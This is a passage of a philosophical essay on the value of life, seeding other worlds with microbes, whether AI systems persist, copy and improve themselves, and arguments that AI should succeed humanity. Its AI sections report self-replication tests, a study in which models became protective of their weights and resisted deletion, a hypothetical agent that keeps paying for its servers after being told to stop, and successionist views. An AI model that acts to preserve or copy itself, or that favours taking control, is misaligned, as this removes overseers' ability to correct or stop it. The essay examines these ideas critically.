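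Dworkin thinks most people treat human life as sacred but don't believe "that the more human lives that are lived the better". If a death were bad only because it meant fewer years of life, contraception would be bad for the same reason. An infant's death would also be worse than a ten-year-old's, since the infant loses more years, but most people think the reverse. Dworkin describes how bad an early death seems to people as a curve that rises from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, stays level until at least early middle age, and then falls.

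He explains this curve by what he calls *frustration*. By the time a girl is fourteen, nature, her parents and the girl herself have put a great deal into her life, and her death wastes it. Nothing has gone into a life that never began, so contraception causes no such waste.

This accounts well for the difference between a death and a birth that never happens, but something can be both sacred and incrementally valuable. An art lover might mourn a burnt Tintoretto and also wish the painter had lived to paint ten more. Dworkin relies on what most people believe to show that life is not incrementally good, but they may be mistaken or may not agree. *Abortion, value and the sanctity of life* (1997) doubts that people on both sides of the abortion debate share a belief in life's intrinsic value, except in a very thin sense.

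Dworkin adds that people care a great deal about the survival of the human species, although future generations don't exist yet. Sacred value can therefore give people a reason to continue something already under way. But one billion people could keep humanity going as well as ten billion could.

Respect for living things mostly fits Dworkin's idea of the sacred. Taylor's rule against harming wild organisms, for example, protects organisms that already exist. Covering lifeless planets with microbes can be justified only if life has incremental value, meaning that more of it is better, or if the purpose is to keep life from dying out.

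### Making people happy and making happy people

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that utilitarians don't have to have children just because those children would be happy, because if a couple decide against having a child, no child misses out on happiness. He later summed up his view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. He still thought it wrong to have a child who would live in agony, because that child would exist and suffer. Philosophers now call this combination of views the *asymmetry*.

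On Narveson's view, a biocentrist can water a thirsty oak for the oak's sake but can't plant one for its sake, because there is not yet an oak to benefit.

"Neutral" is hard to define exactly here. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life has a value of 5, or the same child with a life worth 8. The life worth 8 is better than the life worth 5. But if "neutral" means "equally good", each life is as good as having no child, so the two lives must be equally good, which is a contradiction.

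Narveson's defenders can say instead that adding a happy child makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good, because the two worlds can't be compared so precisely. The philosopher John Broome found a strange consequence of this reply. Suppose the couple already have a daughter whose life is worth 10, and compare three outcomes:

- The daughter has 10 and there is no second child.
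- The daughter has 10 and a second child has 5.
- The daughter has 9 and the second child has 8.

The last outcome seems better than the middle one, since the younger child gains 3 and the elder loses only 1. By neutrality, the middle outcome is no worse than having no second child. The last outcome can't be worse than having no second child either, because then the middle one would be even worse. So the parents can harm their daughter, add a child whose existence is supposed to count for nothing, and not make things worse. This doesn't refute Narveson's idea, but it is a hard implication to accept from an idea that looked like common sense.

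### Adding up the lives

The *total view* avoids this difficulty by counting every life, whether or not its owner would have existed anyway. If wᵢ is how good life i is for whoever lives it, and 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad overall, the value of a population of n lives is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A new life worth 8 adds as much to V as raising the value of an existing life by 8. This would be enough to support step 4, provided that a microbe's life has a value above zero.

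The best-known difficulty comes from Derek Parfit, who called it the *Repugnant Conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An example with invented figures compares ten billion people who have excellent lives with two trillion whose few small pleasures barely outweigh their troubles.

| Population | Number of lives | Value of each life | Total value | Value if extra lives count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
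| Excellent lives | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Barely good lives | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | About 10 billion |

The total view ranks a large enough number of barely good lives above a smaller number of excellent ones. Making the excellent lives even better wouldn't avoid this result, because a still larger number of barely good lives would have greater total value.

The last column shows one way out, Hurka's 1983 proposal that each additional life adds less value when there are already many. The table uses a toy version that multiplies the quality of the lives by n / (1 + n / 10 billion), which never exceeds 10 billion however large n is. The excellent lives now score highest by a wide margin. But if the discount also applies to bad lives, torturing one more person in a crowded galaxy hardly matters. The value of a baby's life would also depend on how many people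 live on unknown planets.

Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They say a life barely worth living is still worth living, and that nobody can really picture two trillion such lives. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists published a joint statement in 2021 arguing that a theory can be acceptable even if it leads to this conclusion. They did not all endorse the total view, but they thought the conclusion had received too much weight in the debate.

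The total view becomes harder to accept when applied to every organism. Mautner estimates that the asteroids could feed about 10³³ microbes. Fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive, so even if one person were worth 10²² microbes, the microbes would be worth more than ten times as much as all people together. A biocentrist can avoid this conclusion by denying that any number of microbes is worth as much as a person. But then she is no longer just adding up the value of lives, and she has to explain how else to choose between them.

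### Cohen on keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought adding up value misrepresents what it is to value something. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who loves a painting wouldn't burn it to get a slightly better one, because she values that particular painting, not just the amount of value it has.

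Cohen distinguished this from sentimental attachment. He was fond of an eraser he had used for years and wouldn't have swapped it for a new one, but his fondness gave other people no reason to preserve it. A fine painting gives everyone such a reason. Cohen also accepted that something much better could justify a loss. As a socialist, he had no wish to preserve injustice merely because it existed.

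A critic could call this a bias towards whatever came first. If the finer painting had already been on the wall, Cohen would have protected that one instead. He could accept this. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a slightly kinder boy, and few people think her loyalty is an error, even though she would have loved the other boy if she had given birth to him.

On Cohen's view, a forester has a reason to keep the oaks in her valley even if a plantation of another tree would contain more value. The view gives her no reason to plant oaks where there are none.

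### Numbers and the three properties

Self-persistence gives the weakest support for adding lives. If a cell matters because it keeps itself going, then feeding it helps it do what makes it valuable, but making a second cell doesn't. At most, persistence gives us reason to want existing things to last longer, and even that reason may not hold indefinitely. In *The Life-Value of Death*, Noonan (2013) argues that prolonging a person's life without limit need not keep adding value to it. He sees people as members of a natural and social world they depend on, and says that a death can be good when it allows fuller life to develop in that world.

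Of the three properties, self-replication gives the strongest support to the view that more life is better, because a thing that replicates produces more things that can replicate. A cell that divides leaves two cells that can divide, and after ten rounds without a death there are 1,024. If replicating is what makes a cell valuable, then a cell that succeeds at it also seems to increase the number of valuable cells.

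However, replication can continue without the population growing. In a pond that always holds a million cells, cells divide every day and others die, and this continues for as long as the pond lasts. Someone who wants two million cells there must value the number of cells or divisions, and not just that the line continues. She must also think that near-identical copies add value, which Kent's argument about Alice gives some reason to doubt.

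Self-improvement concerns how good things are more than how many there are. A gardener who wants the best possible carrots pulls up most of the seedlings so that the rest have room to grow. Natural selection needs a large and varied population, but if improvement is all that matters, most of that population is just a means to it. A machine that redesigned itself could improve without a population.

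### The case for seeding other worlds

These disagreements have practical consequences for *directed panspermia*, the plan to send microbes to lifeless planets around other stars. Mautner thinks that people have a duty to do this. Sivula sets out a more cautious case from four premises:

1. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer elsewhere, since some red dwarf stars shine for trillions of years.
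2. It is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Humanity may destroy itself before it gets round to sending any.

He concludes that people have a *prima facie* duty to spread life, which means a duty that stronger reasons can override.

Sivula adapts the last-man case to support the second premise. In his version, the last person knows that all life will die out after her. She could save fragments of it with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Sivula expects most people to think she does wrong. He also finds it hard to believe that a world in which life ends in 6,000 years would be just as good as one in which it ends in 6 billion.

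These judgements favour life *continuing*, and someone can share them without thinking that more life at any one time is better. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, gives two possible reasons for seeding: to promote value or to conserve what is already valuable. Someone who agrees with Dworkin or Cohen could support a few missions as insurance for the second reason, without wanting to fill the galaxy.

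Sivula compares sending microbes to another planet with conserving the Florida torreya, a rare conifer that people have planted outside its home range to protect it from climate change. The transplanted trees are still torreyas, but after three billion years on another planet, the microbes' descendants might be as different from today's bacteria as elms are. The mission would preserve a line of descent, but not the elms, tigers and people that most of us would want to save.

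Sivula also considers someone who is unsure whether extra life always adds value, adds less and less value, or makes no difference. Seeding does some good on the first two views and only wastes money on the third, so it looks like a good bet. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that some of the extra lives will be bad. Sivula considers that possibility separately, and it changes his conclusion.

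Another risk is that Earth's microbes could wipe out life already on the target planet. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* describes possible precautions, such as aiming at discs of gas and dust where planets are still forming, or giving the microbes a "kill switch". It adds that the case for seeding fails unless many habitable planets are lifeless. Sivula thinks technology might reduce the risk to existing life to an acceptable level.

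### Suffering on seeded worlds

Sivula is more worried by the objection that the microbes might eventually evolve into animals that can suffer. Theologians ask why a good God would make a world with so much cruelty in it. Tomasik, who writes about wild-animal suffering, says future humans should ask themselves the same question before they send out microbes and create such a world.

O'Brien (2021) argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that structural features of natural selection explain why there is so much suffering on Earth and make it predictable elsewhere. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper that discusses O'Brien's argument, identifies scarcity and antagonism as two of these features. It adds that selection will tend to produce creatures that feel pain, since pain helps animals survive.

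The number of young makes matters worse. *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* describes the typical wild animal as having dozens, hundreds or thousands of siblings and dying within hours or days of birth. Sivula gives the example of trout, which lay between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season. Suppose a female lays 3,000 eggs in her life. If the population is steady, only about two of these survive to replace their parents. If a tenth of the others begin to feel before they die, there are about 300 early deaths for every two adult lives. For the total to be positive, the good in each adult life must be more than 150 times the bad in each early death.

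It might be, since a hatchling's death may be over in seconds, an adult trout may live for years, and nobody knows how much either feels. But the calculation shows why we learn little about whether trout lives are good overall from watching healthy adults.

O'Brien has another argument that doesn't depend on this sum. People who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents have duties to their children. Those who send microbes into space can't fulfil these duties, because they will have been dead for perhaps a billion years before anything on the planet is sentient. A defender could reply that the senders don't abandon anyone they could have helped. But someone who knows that she won't be able to look after a child has a reason not to conceive one, and the senders seem to have the same kind of reason not to send microbes.

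Narveson's asymmetry strengthens the objection. If the happiness a life would contain is no reason to create it, but the misery it would contain is a reason not to, then the happy animals on a seeded planet can't justify creating the miserable ones. On the total view they can, if there is enough happiness, but nobody yet knows whether seeding would turn out very good or very bad.

### How defenders can reply

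Some defenders may say that a living galaxy is better than a dead one even if it contains more suffering than happiness. Sivula thinks this will persuade only people who already value life's existence very highly in itself. According to the draft paper, it is presumptuous to create a creature that will suffer for the sake of a value it can never feel.

The reply also suits a biocentrist less well than it seems to. If every organism has a good of its own, a fish eaten on the day it hatches has fared badly in terms of that good, whether or not it felt anything. Most organisms on a seeded planet might fare badly in this sense. A biocentrist who wants to spread life anyway must think that even a very short life is worth having, or care more about the biosphere as a whole than about its members.

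Opposing new wildlife doesn't commit someone to wanting to exterminate the wildlife on Earth, although people sometimes argue in informal discussions that it does. In the draft paper's analogy, someone can think it wrong to conceive a child they intend to abandon without wanting to kill orphans.

Centauri Dreams raises a simpler objection, that all life involves suffering and people choose to live anyway. That is true, but people choose for themselves, usually after finding out what their lives are like. Their choice gives little guidance about animals whose lives may consist mostly of dying.

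A more promising reply would be to seek worlds that will never have animals. Microbes had Earth mostly to themselves for about three billion years, so a planet that stays habitable for only one billion might never produce anything that feels. Such a planet would give a biocentrist life without suffering. But she would have to give up red dwarfs, whose lifespans of trillions of years made Sivula's case so attractive. She would also have to assume that evolution elsewhere takes roughly as long as it did here.

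### Whether to wait

Sivula concludes that people should hold off until they know more about animal welfare and the value of life. Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg reach a similar conclusion in *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025), although their values differ. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg says that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards *welfarism*, the view that what matters is how well lives go for those who live them. Both want a moratorium on the technology until there is a clear strategy for using it without risking astronomical suffering.

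They don't think the technology is far off. According to Centauri Dreams, they suggest that a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough, and that the spores could survive for millions of years on the way. They also estimate that, because the universe is expanding ever faster, about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year, along with about a billion planets that might be habitable.

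The billion planets lost with each year of delay are a tiny share of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. A century's delay would put 300 of them out of reach, or about one in 67 million. If a century of research improved the prospects of the remaining planets by more than that proportion, waiting would be better even on the total view. The lost galaxies are also so far away that they matter only to someone who plans to send probes at close to the speed of light.

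The danger of human extinction is a much better reason to hurry. Sivula cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next century, and if it doesn't, there might be nobody left to send anything. Even a far lower risk would outweigh the loss of 300 galaxies. But people who wait can still seed a planet later, and once they have seeded one, they probably can't undo it.

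The philosopher Tony Milligan, whom Sivula discusses, thinks people should know that their bacteria pose no significant threat before seeding a planet with them, but that this condition could be relaxed if the risk of extinction rose. Relaxing it may be reasonable when the worry is a small chance of harming alien microbes. It is harder to accept when the worry is suffering, because the risk to humanity would not make the hatchlings on a seeded planet suffer any less.

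## Whether today's AI systems persist, copy and improve themselves

Step 5 of the five-step argument is that artificial successors would have at least as much of some property of life as living things do. Nobody has built such a successor, but the nearest candidates are *language models*, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on them. Companies also use them as *agents*, which write software and operate other tools over many steps. Agents can copy files, fix faulty code and help to build better models, so they can seem to persist, replicate and improve themselves already.

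But doing something on request is different from having it as an end of one's own. An agent that copies itself to another computer because an engineer told it to has shown that it can, whereas a bacterium divides without being asked. Most tests of AI systems measure only skill, but step 2 requires the system to have persistence, replication or self-improvement as an end of its own.

### Heylighen's argument

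The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have no ends of their own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism continually produces its own components, and it dies if this process stops.
2. It therefore depends on a supply of resources, and natural selection has given it an inner drive to obtain them and to avoid whatever threatens it.
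3. This difference between what helps the process and what threatens it is the origin of value.
4. A language model doesn't produce its own components and does nothing to secure its energy or hardware. It produces answers for other people, who set its goals.
5. It therefore has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

The second step also lets Heylighen exclude flames and hurricanes. They need a flow of energy too, but he says an outside force drives it. An organism, by contrast, has mechanisms that sort good conditions from bad ones. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal may spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Even a cell's membrane is a simple selector, because it lets in food and keeps out toxins.

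Heylighen finds nothing like this in a language model. If the power failed, the model would stop. The data centre's staff and equipment keep the electricity flowing, and the supply plays no part in what the model writes. When a chatbot writes that a remark has upset it, the only trace is in the record of that conversation. Between prompts, nothing is running that anyone could disturb. Heylighen doubts that a robot body would help much, since a robot is made of inert parts and needs little except a charged battery.

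This is a good description of a chatbot that answers questions, but it fits less well with agents that run for days and manage their own tools.

### An agent that pays its own rent

Heylighen relies on two facts about organisms: they maintain themselves, and natural selection shaped them to do it. But a system could maintain itself without natural selection having shaped it to do so. Suppose an AI agent does programming jobs for strangers, rents servers with the money, and moves to a new provider when the old one closes. If it earns too little, it stops running. This agent secures its own computing resources, and its activity is precarious in a way that a chatbot's isn't.

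The agent still makes none of its own parts. A hermit crab borrows its shell but grows the rest of its body, whereas everything this agent runs on comes from a factory. If having a good of one's own requires full self-production, the agent has none, but it does have one if it is enough to detect threats to one's continued activity and act against them.

It also matters why the agent pays the rent. If its owner told it to keep a website online, paying is part of the job, and it would presumably stop if the owner cancelled the job. Stopping wouldn't prove that the agent has no good of its own, because a soldier certainly has one and may still let himself die on orders. But if the agent kept finding new ways to pay after its owner had told it to stop, and no simple fault explained this, it would be much harder to say that it was only pursuing someone else's goal.

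Heylighen seems willing to attribute intrinsic values to some agents that don't produce their own components. He warns in his conclusion that agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve intrinsic values and compete with people for electricity. But those agents might still run on chips that people had made. If so, either intrinsic values don't require a system to produce its own components, or these agents wouldn't have intrinsic values. The warning is plausible, which suggests that self-production matters less than his main argument implies.

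The other fact, origin in natural selection, doesn't seem essential either. Heylighen himself describes AI training as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, since it strengthens responses that succeed and weakens those that fail. People do select models for usefulness, but farmers select Merino sheep for usefulness too, and the sheep still have a good of their own. Calling a preference "acquired" also doesn't show that it belongs to someone else. A woman's love of opera is her own even if she picked it up from her father's records.

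A system's origin is still evidence about whether it strives to survive. If people have selected a model for giving helpful answers, we have less reason to expect it to strive for survival than if it came from a long line of survivors. But its behaviour could outweigh that evidence.

### Surviving in order to do something else

An agent might also protect itself without valuing its survival. Several writers on AI, including Nick Bostrom, have argued that a capable agent would protect itself and remove obstacles because survival is useful for almost any goal.

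Heylighen thinks this assumes an impossible amount of calculation. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, the number of possible games is

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so no agent could list every obstacle to its goal, let alone plan for each one. Language models avoid the problem by choosing plausible next steps, and Heylighen thinks that the human values in their training text guide those choices.

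The calculation shows that an agent can't examine everything, but chess programs beat the best human players without examining every game. An agent can also notice an obstacle without listing them all, for example by reading a message that its server will shut down at noon. Heylighen's better point is that training on human writing may keep a model from considering some ways to prevent the shutdown, because they are too strange or too wrong. This isn't guaranteed, since it depends on how well the training worked.

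Even if Bostrom is right, an agent that survives only to finish a job has no stake in surviving after the job is done, and it would delete itself if that finished the job sooner.

### What the tests of copying show

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

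The tests are simplified, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also found no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

Models have since become better at the whole process. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së të vetëkopjohen*, an Albanian news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a laboratory test by Palisade Research. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the copying task in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in October 2026 that small models might be only months away from spreading among ordinary internet-connected devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models managed many of the steps but struggled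 with the full sequence, while some stronger models completed it in simplified tests.

Outside the laboratory, a copy needs somewhere to run for a long time, and usually somebody has to pay for it. Albeu reports that researchers still regard this as a serious obstacle. Copying under these conditions would also start to require self-persistence.

These results make it hard to deny that some models can replicate in the right surroundings. The models also contribute more to their own copying than the one-byte program did, because they have to work out where a copy could run. But the researchers set up the tests to find out whether the models could replicate, so the results don't show that the models want to.

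Companies, rather than the models themselves, make most existing copies of AI models, so that a popular model can serve many users at once.

### What it means for Claude to lead research

The best evidence of self-improvement comes from the companies' own research. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This means it worked at AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with people, but none was at AL5.

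These are Anthropic's own figures about its own product, and they measure who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no time at all, and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work. So we can't conclude from the 26 per cent figure that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

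Heylighen doubts that self-improvement can go very far on its own. He accepts that AI can make software more efficient, but says that a system can't learn things about the world that aren't in its data just by working on itself. This objection is strong against a program that only works on itself, but weaker against agents that run experiments, since experiments produce new data. The pace of those experiments varies, though, and an agent can run far more of them in a day if it is testing software than if it has to grow wheat.

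This also may not be *self*-improvement, because the model that does the research usually stays the same. Its work goes into a successor, much as a violin teacher's work goes into a pupil.

### Which self?

When an engineer deletes a model from a computer, it isn't obvious what has ended, because "model" can refer to different things. It can mean the *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, or a *running instance*, which uses those weights in one conversation or task. It can also mean a family of models, such as all the versions of Claude. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that instances serving different users at the same time can't access each other's memories. Deleting one copy of the weights may end an instance but leave other copies intact and the family almost unchanged.

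The answers for the three properties depend on which of these we mean, and a company together with its models is a further possibility.

| What "itself" refers to | Does it keep itself in existence? | Does it copy itself? | Does it improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running instance | Hardly, since others supply its power and hardware | It can start copies in some tests | Within a task, by using what it has already found out |
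| A set of weights | No, it merely lasts, like a boulder | No, people or instances copy it | No, it normally stays fixed after training |
| A family of models | Only with a company's support | It gains new members, which people and models build together | Yes, in part, when its members help to build better ones |
| A company with its models | Yes, it buys power, replaces hardware and hires staff | Rarely | Yes, by the standard of building more capable models |

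A single *E. coli* cell has persistence, copying and improvement, but no single thing in the table has all three. Taking persistence from the last row, copying from the first and improvement from the third therefore wouldn't show that AI has everything that life has.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows why a model's own account of what it is can't settle the matter. Hao and Ho trained several versions of each of five language models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" referred to its weights, another that it referred to a single running instance, and others that it referred to a family, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements.

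Hao and Ho then asked the models to choose what should happen in imaginary situations. Each version became more protective of whatever it had learned to call itself. For example, the models that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. They usually didn't mind being shut down if an identical copy would take over:

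| What the model learned to call "I" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves an extra copy of itself that serves no practical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| One running instance | 11% | 5% | 24% |

So a model's answers can show a preference for its own survival or replication even though nobody trained it to have one. This seems to conflict with Heylighen's view that models lack any motive for self-preservation, though he could reply that the preference is acquired. The models may have picked it up from human writing, in which people who describe what they are usually also want to go on existing.

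However, the preference is weak evidence that the models have a good of their own. Hao and Ho measured only what the models chose in hypothetical cases, and no model acted to protect anything. The same model would defend its weights or let them go depending on which dialogues it had learned from, whereas a cell repairs its own membrane regardless of what we tell it.

If we instead look for what maintains the system, as we would with a cell, the best candidate is the company. It keeps its models running, decides which to copy and pays for the research that improves them. But its employees still do much of this work, so the company isn't an example of artificial beings that persist, copy and improve themselves without us. A future company might hand its remaining human tasks to machines, including buying power and repairing hardware. Together, those machines might then maintain themselves much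 as an ant colony does.

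## Arguments that artificial successors should take over

Machines that maintained themselves the way an ant colony does might one day take the place humans now hold. People predicted this before computers existed, and one of the first to do so wanted to prevent it. *Successionism* is the view that it would be good if suitable artificial successors replaced humanity, or at least that people should welcome it.

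### From Samuel Butler to the present

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called for the destruction of every machine. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

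A century later some engineers were looking forward to the change. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In 2017 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", though he hoped people would merge with the machines rather than fade away. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

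Page took the charge of speciesism from animal ethics, where it means giving less weight to a creature's interests merely because of its species. But someone can give full weight to a digital mind's pain and still object to being replaced by that mind. Similarly, a Dane can object to Swedes replacing the Danes without thinking that Swedes matter less.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, attended a symposium on "worthy successors" in New York in September 2025. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company told her that he wouldn't mind if no humans survived, because human writing had been used to train the machines. Others wanted to enhance humans or merge them with AI. Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential, but attendance is weak evidence of agreement.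 One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool, and Samuel rejects successionism.

Some of the people who build AI oppose a takeover by artificial successors. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, told Jacobin that Page and others like him were "playing dice with humanity's future" (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (reported in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

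Handing over control is different from replacement, however. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that top AI executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, disavows the idea. Even people who accept it may want humanity to survive. People could live comfortably forever under machines that made every important decision, or they could stay in charge until the last of them died and left the world to machines.

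### Sutton on why succession will happen

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gave four premises for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people don't agree about how to run it.
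2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. This argument is a forecast about competition and does not depend on persistence, replication or self-improvement. It would apply equally to machines that never copied or improved themselves.

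The argument needs its first premise because a united world could decide to stop developing superintelligence. But countries don't have to agree about how to run the world to ban one thing. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder to ban because it would have no comparable substitute, whereas refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals. If the premise is true, a ban is unlikely but still possible.

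The fourth premise fits the history between humans and chimpanzees better than the history among humans. For example, the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not end up controlling it. Sutton could reply that a physicist and a president differ far less in intelligence than a president and a superintelligence would, and he may be right.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that succession would be good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that doesn't make it a good outcome. In the interview, Sutton separates the question of whether succession will happen from whether it would be good, and says it could turn out well or badly. He is less careful in *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, where he says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".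 Courage may be the right response to anything inevitable, even a terminal illness, but inevitability alone is no reason for pride.

Inevitability also gives people little reason to help, because helping can change only when the event happens and who brings it about. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes the technologists Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. That gives someone a reason to go first only if they would do it better than the others.

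### Sutton on why people should welcome it

Sutton bases his case for welcoming succession on a history of the universe in four stages. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, life arose on a planet, and now living things are making designed ones. He calls people, animals and plants *replicators* because they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work, as when parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, he says, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds. Eventually AIs may design other AIs, and intelligent beings may not replicate at all.

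This reverses Mautner's view that propagation is the purpose of life. By Mautner's standard, a universe in which nothing replicated would have lost what mattered, even if its inhabitants were clever. Sutton's argument comes closest to relying on self-improvement, since each generation of AIs could deliberately make the next one better. But he gives his highest praise to the fact that someone would understand how the new beings work.

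It isn't clear why being understood would make artificial successors more valuable. A mechanic may understand her bicycle far better than she understands her daughter, but she doesn't think the bicycle matters more. Understanding is an achievement of the person who understands. Sutton calls the discovery of how intelligence works a great success for science and the humanities, and it could well be one. People could be proud of that success without putting the resulting AI in charge.

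Today's AI systems hardly fit Sutton's description of designed things. Engineers design the training process, but the process sets billions of numbers that nobody chose and that researchers can only partly interpret. In this respect, training resembles breeding about as much as it resembles building. Sutton expects researchers to understand intelligence eventually, so he could say that his praise applies only to what they build after that. But then he would have given no reason to welcome successors that arrive earlier.

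The order of the stages doesn't support the argument either, because a later stage can be worse. Sutton asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had used that phrase in ethics for a viewpoint from which one individual's good counts for no more than another's. Unlike Sidgwick's viewpoint, the sequence from dust to design doesn't take into account how well anyone's life goes.

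Sutton adds that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. Patel replies that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human too. Sutton also says he is open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answers that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

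Patel and Sutton come closest to agreeing when Patel suggests giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone shares, but he says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his four premises. If nobody can stop succession, nobody can refuse it, and the people who build and buy the machines can't consent for everyone else.

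### Effective accelerationism and the laws of physics

The movement known as *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, also appeals to the history of the universe, but it bases the appeal on thermodynamics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon started it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Kulveit quotes, makes roughly this argument:

1. Life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which helps it to preserve and replicate its form.
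2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns more of it into entropy.
3. People should help this process to go faster.

Self-persistence and self-replication carry the first step, and growth in the use of energy carries the rest. The word "exponentially" refers to some real results in physics. Suppose that a small system goes through a series of steps and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. The chance that the steps happen in that order, compared with the chance that they happen in reverse, is

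P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the steps are about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards. This helps explain why ash and smoke don't turn back into a log. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse. It doesn't imply that, of two different processes, the one that releases more heat is likelier. For example, a log would release a lot of heat by burning, but it can lie in a dry shed for a century without catching fire.

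Even if the second step is true, a general tendency gives no one a reason to help it along. Gravity pulls everything down, but people still fit handrails to stairs. The tendency also couldn't guide a decision, because a parliament that banned advanced AI would obey the laws of thermodynamics just as fully as one that subsidised it. Nietzsche made the same objection to the Stoics' rule of living according to nature.

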